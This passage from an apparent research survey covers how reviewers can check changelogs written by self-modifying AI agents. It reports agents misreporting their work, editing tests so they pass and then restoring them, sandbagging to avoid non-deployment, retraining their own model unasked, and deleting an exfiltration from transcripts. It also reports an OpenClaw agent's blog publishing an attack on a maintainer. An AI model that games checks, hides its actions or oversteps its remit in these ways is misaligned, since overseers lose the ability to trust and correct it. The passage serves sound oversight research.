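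Even so, the experiment suggests that a self-modifying agent might notice that a note is wrong and still act on it, or break a working tool to make it match the note. A sentence telling the agent to trust the code over the note could help with claims about what a tool does. It would help less with a claim such as "tested", because the code doesn't show which tests the agent ran.

### Misleading reasons that survive selection

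A false entry in the record can persist for many rounds if the system keeps the edit it came with. Pu and colleagues argue that this can happen when a system selects edits using explanations nobody has validated. They start from findings that the faithfulness measures tested by Gur-Arieh and colleagues are unreliable. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity to find out what drives its behaviour are also unreliable, because they can switch on pathways the model doesn't normally use. A system that relies on either kind of evidence can keep an edit with a convincing but misleading rationale, and later proposals can build on that rationale.

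Pu and colleagues similarly argue that if an agent uses an unchecked diagnosis of a failure as evidence or feedback for the next round, it can preserve any mistake in that diagnosis. Both arguments are plausible, but they combine results from separate studies, and neither is based on measurements of misleading rationales across successive versions of an agent.

Selecting edits by test score doesn't keep errors out of the record, because a useful edit can come with a false rationale. For example, one of the best prompts for Melcer and colleagues' logic puzzles scored well because it falsely claimed that such puzzles always have definite answers. A later editor would have no reason to doubt a claim in such a successful prompt, and could repeat it in a prompt for puzzles where "unknown" is often the right answer.

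Pu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which an unsafe instruction persisted in a self-modifying agent. The system, Hyperagents, has an editor that can rewrite both an agent and the editing procedure. Roesner and Kohno gave the system benchmark tasks involving websites with self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. In response, the editor added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which programs use to confirm that they have reached the right site. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless held-out tasks.

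The instruction survived further rounds on a clean benchmark. It disappeared only when the researchers used a benchmark that explicitly penalised the insecure behaviour. The editor has little pressure to remove text that doesn't lower the score, so a false claim about an edit could persist as this harmful instruction did.

### Edits with no clear author

An agent editing its own harness may need to know who wrote a line to decide whether to trust it. This can be difficult in OpenClaw, a framework for running personal AI agents. OpenClaw describes the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, the framework inserts this file into the model's input in normal sessions, so an agent that edits the file is modifying itself.

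OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* permits the agent to edit the file ("This file is yours to evolve") and instructs it, "If you change this file, tell the user". But that instruction is in the same file, so a careless edit could remove it. Telling the user also does little for the agent's next session, which starts from the files. The guide advises against turning SOUL.md into a changelog, which keeps the personality description short but means that any history of the edits has to be somewhere else. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), the agent, its subagents, its owner, or an attacker who steers the agent with planted text can edit OpenClaw's files. The current file doesn't show which of them made an edit.

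In February 2026, a dispute over an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun was partly about this question. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected the agent's code, an article attacking him appeared on the agent's blog. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. Shambaugh reproduced the operator's statement and the agent's personality file in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog.

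The file contained the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", neither of which is in OpenClaw's current template. The operator said they did not know when these lines were added or changed. The file still contained the instruction to tell the user about edits. The operator described supervising the agent little and sending it replies of five to ten words. The agent may have added the lines without saying so, or mentioned them in a message that the operator overlooked. The operator may also have written them and forgotten.

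The file's line on free speech misspells "amendment", which suggests a human wrote it, but other lines read like a model's writing. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, and he thought the file was probably a mixture of the operator's text and the agent's edits. The agent's own account was also unclear: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

Shambaugh also warns that nobody can verify the operator's identity and that the published file may be invented, so the case doesn't establish that MJ Rathbun rewrote its own personality. Even someone with a strong reason to investigate could learn little from the finished file about who wrote it.

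The extent of an edit can be even harder to determine later when an agent changes its weights. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a test in which a coding agent had to fix an application's incorrect answers. The agent retrained and replaced the model behind the application, which was also the model that would run future instances of the agent. Nobody had instructed it to train or replace a model. Irregular's executive summary does not include what the agent told the user. An entry such as "retrained the model to correct its answers" would have been true, but the next editor could not have learned from it what else the training had changed.

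## How a changelog can be checked

Checking a changelog takes more effort as the reviewer moves from the diff to the action log to new runs of the agent, so it makes sense to check every edit against its diff and save new runs for the few edits that matter most.

### Comparing the message with the diff

A language model can compare a commit message with a diff in seconds. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such comparisons catch a false message. The researchers took human-written commits from Apache's open-source projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite many of the messages so that each contained one kind of error. Automatic filtering left 32,160 accurate messages and 19,967 false ones. The researchers read 700 of the messages labeled false and agreed that 694 were false.

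Six open models from 2024 and 2025 then judged each message, and Kimi K2 was the best at catching errors. The averages below come from the paper's figures for each model.

| Error in the message | Caught, average of six models | Caught by Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong file | 73% | 91% |
| Wrong component | 69% | 92% |
| Extra change that never happened | 66% | 94% |
| Wrong operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 66% | 82% |
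| Important change left out | 64% | 85% |
| Wrong function name | 61% | 82% |
| Wrong purpose | 47% | 67% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher average, with 86% of false messages caught. But its results by type of error work out to 64%, and 86% matches the share of accurate messages that the models accepted, so the paper appears to have swapped the two figures.

Kimi K2 also flagged 17% of the accurate messages. This error rate matters more when false messages are rare. If 50 messages in 1,000 were false, Kimi K2 would catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 165 others, so about four out of five flags would be false alarms. Instructing it to reason step by step raised the share of wrong purposes it caught to 82%, but also raised the share of accurate messages it flagged to 22%.

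Models are worst at checking the stated purpose of a change because the diff often doesn't show why the change was made. In one example, a programmer removed a debugging line from Apache Doris, a database. According to the altered message, this improved monitoring, and the model gpt-oss-20b accepted that explanation under every style of prompt. The programmer actually removed the line because it could trigger a bug. Nobody could learn that from the diff alone, or check most of the diagnoses and reasons in an agent's changelog that way.

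An agent's description of a change can also match the diff and still mislead the reader about its effect. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious security findings. The diff contained the new default, but the page always requested 100 results, so the default never applied. A self-modifying agent could make the same mistake by changing a tool's default when the rest of its harness overrides that default.

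### Working backwards from the patch

Someone who has already read the changelog may find in the diff what they expect to find. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, describe a method called RETRACE that hides the original request from the model that interprets the patch. It works on bug fixes in four steps:

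1. A model reads the bug report and the agent's log, but not the patch. It writes out the evidence the agent found, the reasoning that connects it to the bug, and the repair the agent intended.
2. The model separately reads the patch and a version of the log without the bug report. It describes the problem that the patch appears to solve.
3. The model compares this description with the real bug report and rates them as the same, partly the same or different. It also compares the patch with the intended repair from step 1.
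4. If something doesn't match, the agent gets a note on whether to reconsider its reasoning, its code or both, and tries again.

Li and colleagues compared this with Self-Refine, in which the model revises its patch after rereading it alongside the bug report. They ran both methods on mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. The figures are the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Agent and model | Agent alone | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
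|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini (500 tasks) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 (500 tasks) | 75.8 | 74.0 | 79.4 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini (120 tasks) | 37.5 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 (120 tasks) | 62.5 | 64.2 | 70.0 |

RETRACE did best in every row, at about the same cost per task as mini-SWE-agent alone. But each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to luck. With OpenHands and GPT-5 mini, ordinary rereading produced most of the gain. On 120 randomly chosen tasks, step 1 alone and step 2 alone each raised mini-SWE-agent's score from 50.0% to 56.7%, and the full method raised it to 60.8%.

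These success rates measure bug fixing, not how often the method would catch a false changelog. Step 1 also reconstructs the agent's reasoning instead of testing the reasons the agent gave. Still, a reviewer could borrow the idea by asking a model to describe a self-modification without showing it the changelog. For the invented edit to the test tool, the model would probably list a longer timeout, a stop at the first failing test and shorter output. The changelog mentions only the timeout, so comparing it with the model's description would reveal the two omissions.

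The same model would probably also infer that the edit was meant for slow test suites, and so agree with the changelog's mistaken diagnosis. A reader can use the patch to work out which problem the agent had in mind, but would need the log of the failed run to see that the real problem was an endless loop.

### Comparing each claim with the log

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare an agent's report with the log of the work before it. The model picks out each checkable claim, looks for evidence in the log, and gives a verdict with an excerpt and a reason. The researchers instructed it to look for the kinds of error they had found in real sessions, such as crediting a test to the wrong version. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

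The test used the claims that the researchers had been able to settle in their random sample of reports. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of its alarms were correct. The plain request caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of its alarms were correct. For every 100 unfaithful claims, that works out as follows:

| | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87 | 13 | 9 |
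| Plain request | 60 | 40 | 16 |

About one claim in five in this sample was unfaithful. If only one in twenty were, FaithDetector would raise about one false alarm for every two correct ones, because there would be many more faithful claims for it to flag by mistake.

Some of the false alarms occurred because FaithDetector applied a stricter standard of proof than the researchers did. In one case, an agent reported that installing a project's packages had created a file. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never looked for the file afterwards.

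Checking a changelog against the agent's log works best for claims about tests and actions. It can also show that the agent never tested a diagnosis, though it often can't establish the true cause. It can't confirm a prediction, because the log ends before the effect appears.

Nobody has tested FaithDetector on agents that modify themselves. The researchers derived its list of errors from some sessions in the SWE-chat collection and tested it on reports from others, so it may do worse on a different kind of report. They also warn that an agent trained to satisfy an imperfect detector might learn to evade it. The detector also needs an intact log, and a self-modifying agent may be able to alter its log.

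### A record the agent cannot edit

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that even a reliable record of an agent's actions can mislead. In his pilot, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, repaired Python programs whose tests contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass them all. Software outside the agent's control re-ran the original tests and logged every change to a file.

In 9 of the first 12 runs, the agent edited the contradictory test and declared the task done. A label based only on the agent's actions counted all nine declarations as false. But the agent had disclosed the edit in all nine reports, for instance by writing that it had fixed a typo in the test. "Typo" makes the edit sound more innocent than it was, but a reader would have known that the test had changed. Checking whether an agent hid something therefore requires both the record of its actions and its report.

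Ghosh then ran larger experiments with Claude models. Each programming task had tests that no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. A program outside the agent's workspace digitally signed the record of each tool call so that later tampering could be detected.

In three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed a test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and then restored the original. The signed record showed the edit, which a diff of the finished files would have missed. An agent that did this to its own harness could truthfully report that the tests had passed and leave a clean diff.

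Ghosh also wrote scripted agents to show what happens when an agent can edit its own transcript. One read a fake password, sent it out and then deleted both actions from the transcript. A simple keyword checker run on the transcript missed them, but the signed record still contained them. Sonnet had the same opportunity in 40 runs and never edited its transcript, so the demonstration shows a weakness in the setup, not a tendency of the model.

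Even with a signed record, catching cheats depends on how the record is checked. Fixed rules caught only 27 of 55 cheats, because many of the special cases in the code didn't contain the test values the rules looked for. A language model caught all 55, but that model was Sonnet 5.5, which had also produced most of the cheats, and the agents hadn't tried to disguise any of them.

The software that keeps the record must be outside the harness that the agent is allowed to edit. The log markers that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 removed were inside the harness it was allowed to edit.

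### Removing one edit at a time

To test whether an edit has its predicted effect, a reviewer can remove it and run the agent again. If S is the score on held-out tasks,

effect of edit i = S(full harness) − S(harness without edit i)

Suppose the full harness solves 52% of the tasks and the same harness without the edit solves 49%. The edit then appears to add three percentage points.

Testing the harness with an edit removed measures what the edit contributes now, which may differ from what it contributed when the agent made it. If two edits fix the same fault, both will look useless, because removing either leaves the other in place. If a later edit relies on a tool that an earlier one added, removing the earlier edit can break the harness and make that edit look more valuable than it is. To judge the original prediction, the reviewer should compare the version just before the edit with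 the version just after it.

The cost of testing edits separately rises quickly. A reviewer with 40 edits needs 41 versions, including the full harness. Running each version twice on 100 held-out tasks takes 8,200 attempts. Li and colleagues paid about $0.07 per SWE-bench Verified task with mini-SWE-agent and their small models, and at that price the attempts would cost about $570. Larger models and longer tasks cost much more.

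Even 200 attempts per version would be too few to detect most effects, because with a success rate near 50%, the margin of error for a difference between versions is about ten points either way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the average gain from parent to child was 1.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect, a test would need up to about 4,400 attempts per version, or about $12,500 for all 41. It makes sense to test only a few edits this way, or to remove edits in groups and look more closely at any group whose removal changes the success rate.

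Narrow claims are much cheaper to check. If an agent claims that an edit fixed task 31, the reviewer can run that task five times without the edit and five times with it for about 70 cents.

The agent must not have access to the held-out tests. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before the designers added defences. The designers now withhold the tests until grading and undo any changes to test files. Hidden tests can still be weak, because incorrect code can pass a test suite that covers too few cases (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026).

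No number of these runs will reveal why the agent chose the edit. That takes a counterfactual test.

### Asking the agent to confess

Agents will sometimes disclose a shortcut when asked to report on their work. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 produced 52 of the 55 cheats in Ghosh's experiments and mentioned none of those 52 while working, mostly because they wrote no visible text. Ghosh then asked each agent for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know, and the agents disclosed all 55. They may disclose less in an ordinary changelog, because this request explicitly invited disclosure.

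OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own behavior honestly. After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a separate report, called a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed them, and notes anything it was unsure about. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. The model can therefore be rewarded both for an answer that cheats and for admitting that it cheated.

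In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI's definition suggests this is a share of all answers. If so, a model that broke instructions in half its answers would have failed to confess 8.8% of those violations.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, cheating earns more reward. But once it has cheated, it can easily show how, and the grader can easily check. If a false confession convinces the grader half the time and an honest one does so more often, confessing honestly earns more reward.

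In one experiment that fits this reasoning, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same grader also scored the confessions, yet as training continued, the model came to admit the wrong lengths in nearly 100% of cases.

The main objection is that a model can confess only what it recognises. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Many false claims in changelogs are of this kind. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. The agent apparently believed its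 report, so it would have had nothing to confess.

Confessions are better suited to revealing deliberate shortcuts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification. In 97% of them, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, so it had knowledge that a confession could reveal. What the agents told the user varied widely between models.

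A model may also confess to an action but not to the reason for it. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The trained model was generally more likely to say plainly that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. Its confessions seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), where the prompt warned that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit. The equivalent in a self-modifying agent would be a changelog that describes the diff honestly but omits the reason for it.

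Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer the questions people ask without disclosing what they didn't think to ask about. It is also unclear how much the training improved honesty, because the tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour in the model's answers, not lies in its confessions. The model may only have become more thorough.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) found that training models to admit simple factual errors also made them admit hidden objectives they had denied under questioning. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to flag misconduct as it happened, and the flags caught cases that an outside monitor missed. Anthropic found that simple prompting and fine-tuning worked better than several more elaborate techniques for making models honest.

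A confession can be false too. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. A reviewer should therefore check a confession against the log before accepting it.

### Reviewing forty edits in a day

Suppose an agent has made 40 edits to its harness, and one person has eight hours to decide which to keep, or twelve minutes per edit if the time is split equally. Each changelog entry contains six claims, for a total of 240. If the agent errs as often as the agents in Yang and colleagues' sample, about 48 of those claims are unfaithful, concentrated in about 15 entries.

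The reviewer starts a detector like FaithDetector and has another model describe each diff without seeing the changelog. At the published rates, the detector would flag about 46 claims, including 4 false alarms, and miss 6 unfaithful claims. The reviewer then divides the day as follows:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Collect the records, and look for edits to logging, tests or changelog instructions | 30 |
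| Read the ten edits with the widest effects | 120 |
| Compare the flagged claims with the log | 140 |
| Read six of the remaining edits, picked at random | 60 |
| Choose edits to remove and test, and read the results | 60 |
| Correct the changelog and decide what to keep | 70 |

Edits to the logging are checked first because they could undermine every later check. The next ten checked are edits to tools, permissions, memory and standing instructions, which affect many tasks.

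For these ten, the reviewer reads the diff before the changelog. There is some evidence that descriptions can mislead readers. Yang and colleagues cite a user study by Ferdowsi and colleagues in which a programmer relied on a code comment that didn't match what the code did. They also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers relied on change summaries to oversee agents' work. A false summary could therefore lead a reviewer to skip a bad edit altogether. One programmer and a set of interviews can't show how often that happens. A better test would give reviewers the same diffs with an accurate changelog, a false one or none, and count the faults they find.

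The reviewer can check flagged claims by asking questions that Yang and colleagues propose. Which required outcome has the agent established, and under what conditions? Does the evidence belong to this version? What does the full output show? Which observation separates the stated cause from other possible causes?

The random sample is meant to catch false claims the models missed, but with only six edits it can miss them too. If 20 edits remain and 6 of them contain a false claim, a six-edit sample will include none of those 6 about 8% of the time.

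The agent attempts 100 held-out tasks twice with each of six versions of the harness: the original, the final version, and four variants of the final version, each with a different selected edit removed. At $0.07 per attempt, the 1,200 attempts cost $84.

Suppose one of the four is the invented edit to the test tool. The reviewer reads the diff and finds three changes, but the changelog mentions only one. The detector has flagged the claim that all 14 tests passed on the final version, and the reviewer confirms from the log that the agent added a line after running them. In the log of task 31, the reviewer finds an endless loop in the agent's own solution. Five new attempts at task 31 with the original tool and five with the edited tool all fail.

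The held-out results don't show whether the edit helps. The final harness succeeds in 104 of 200 attempts, and the version without the edit succeeds in 98. The difference is three percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten. The reviewer keeps the longer timeout, which does little harm, and restores the full test output, because nothing in the record justifies discarding it. The reviewer doesn't test the agent's reason for preferring the timeout to parallel tests, because that would take dozens more runs and wouldn't change this decision.

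Yang and colleagues recommend that records for later agents keep established results, with their evidence, separate from checks that nobody has done yet. The reviewer reruns the tool's tests on the corrected version and replaces the agent's entry with this one:

> Checks have established that the test timeout is now 300 seconds instead of 60, that the tool runs every test and returns the full output, and that all 14 of its own tests pass on this version (log attached). They also established that Task 31 still fails because the agent's solution contains an endless loop. This version's effect on held-out tasks and the agent's reason for choosing a longer timeout over parallel tests have not yet been checked.
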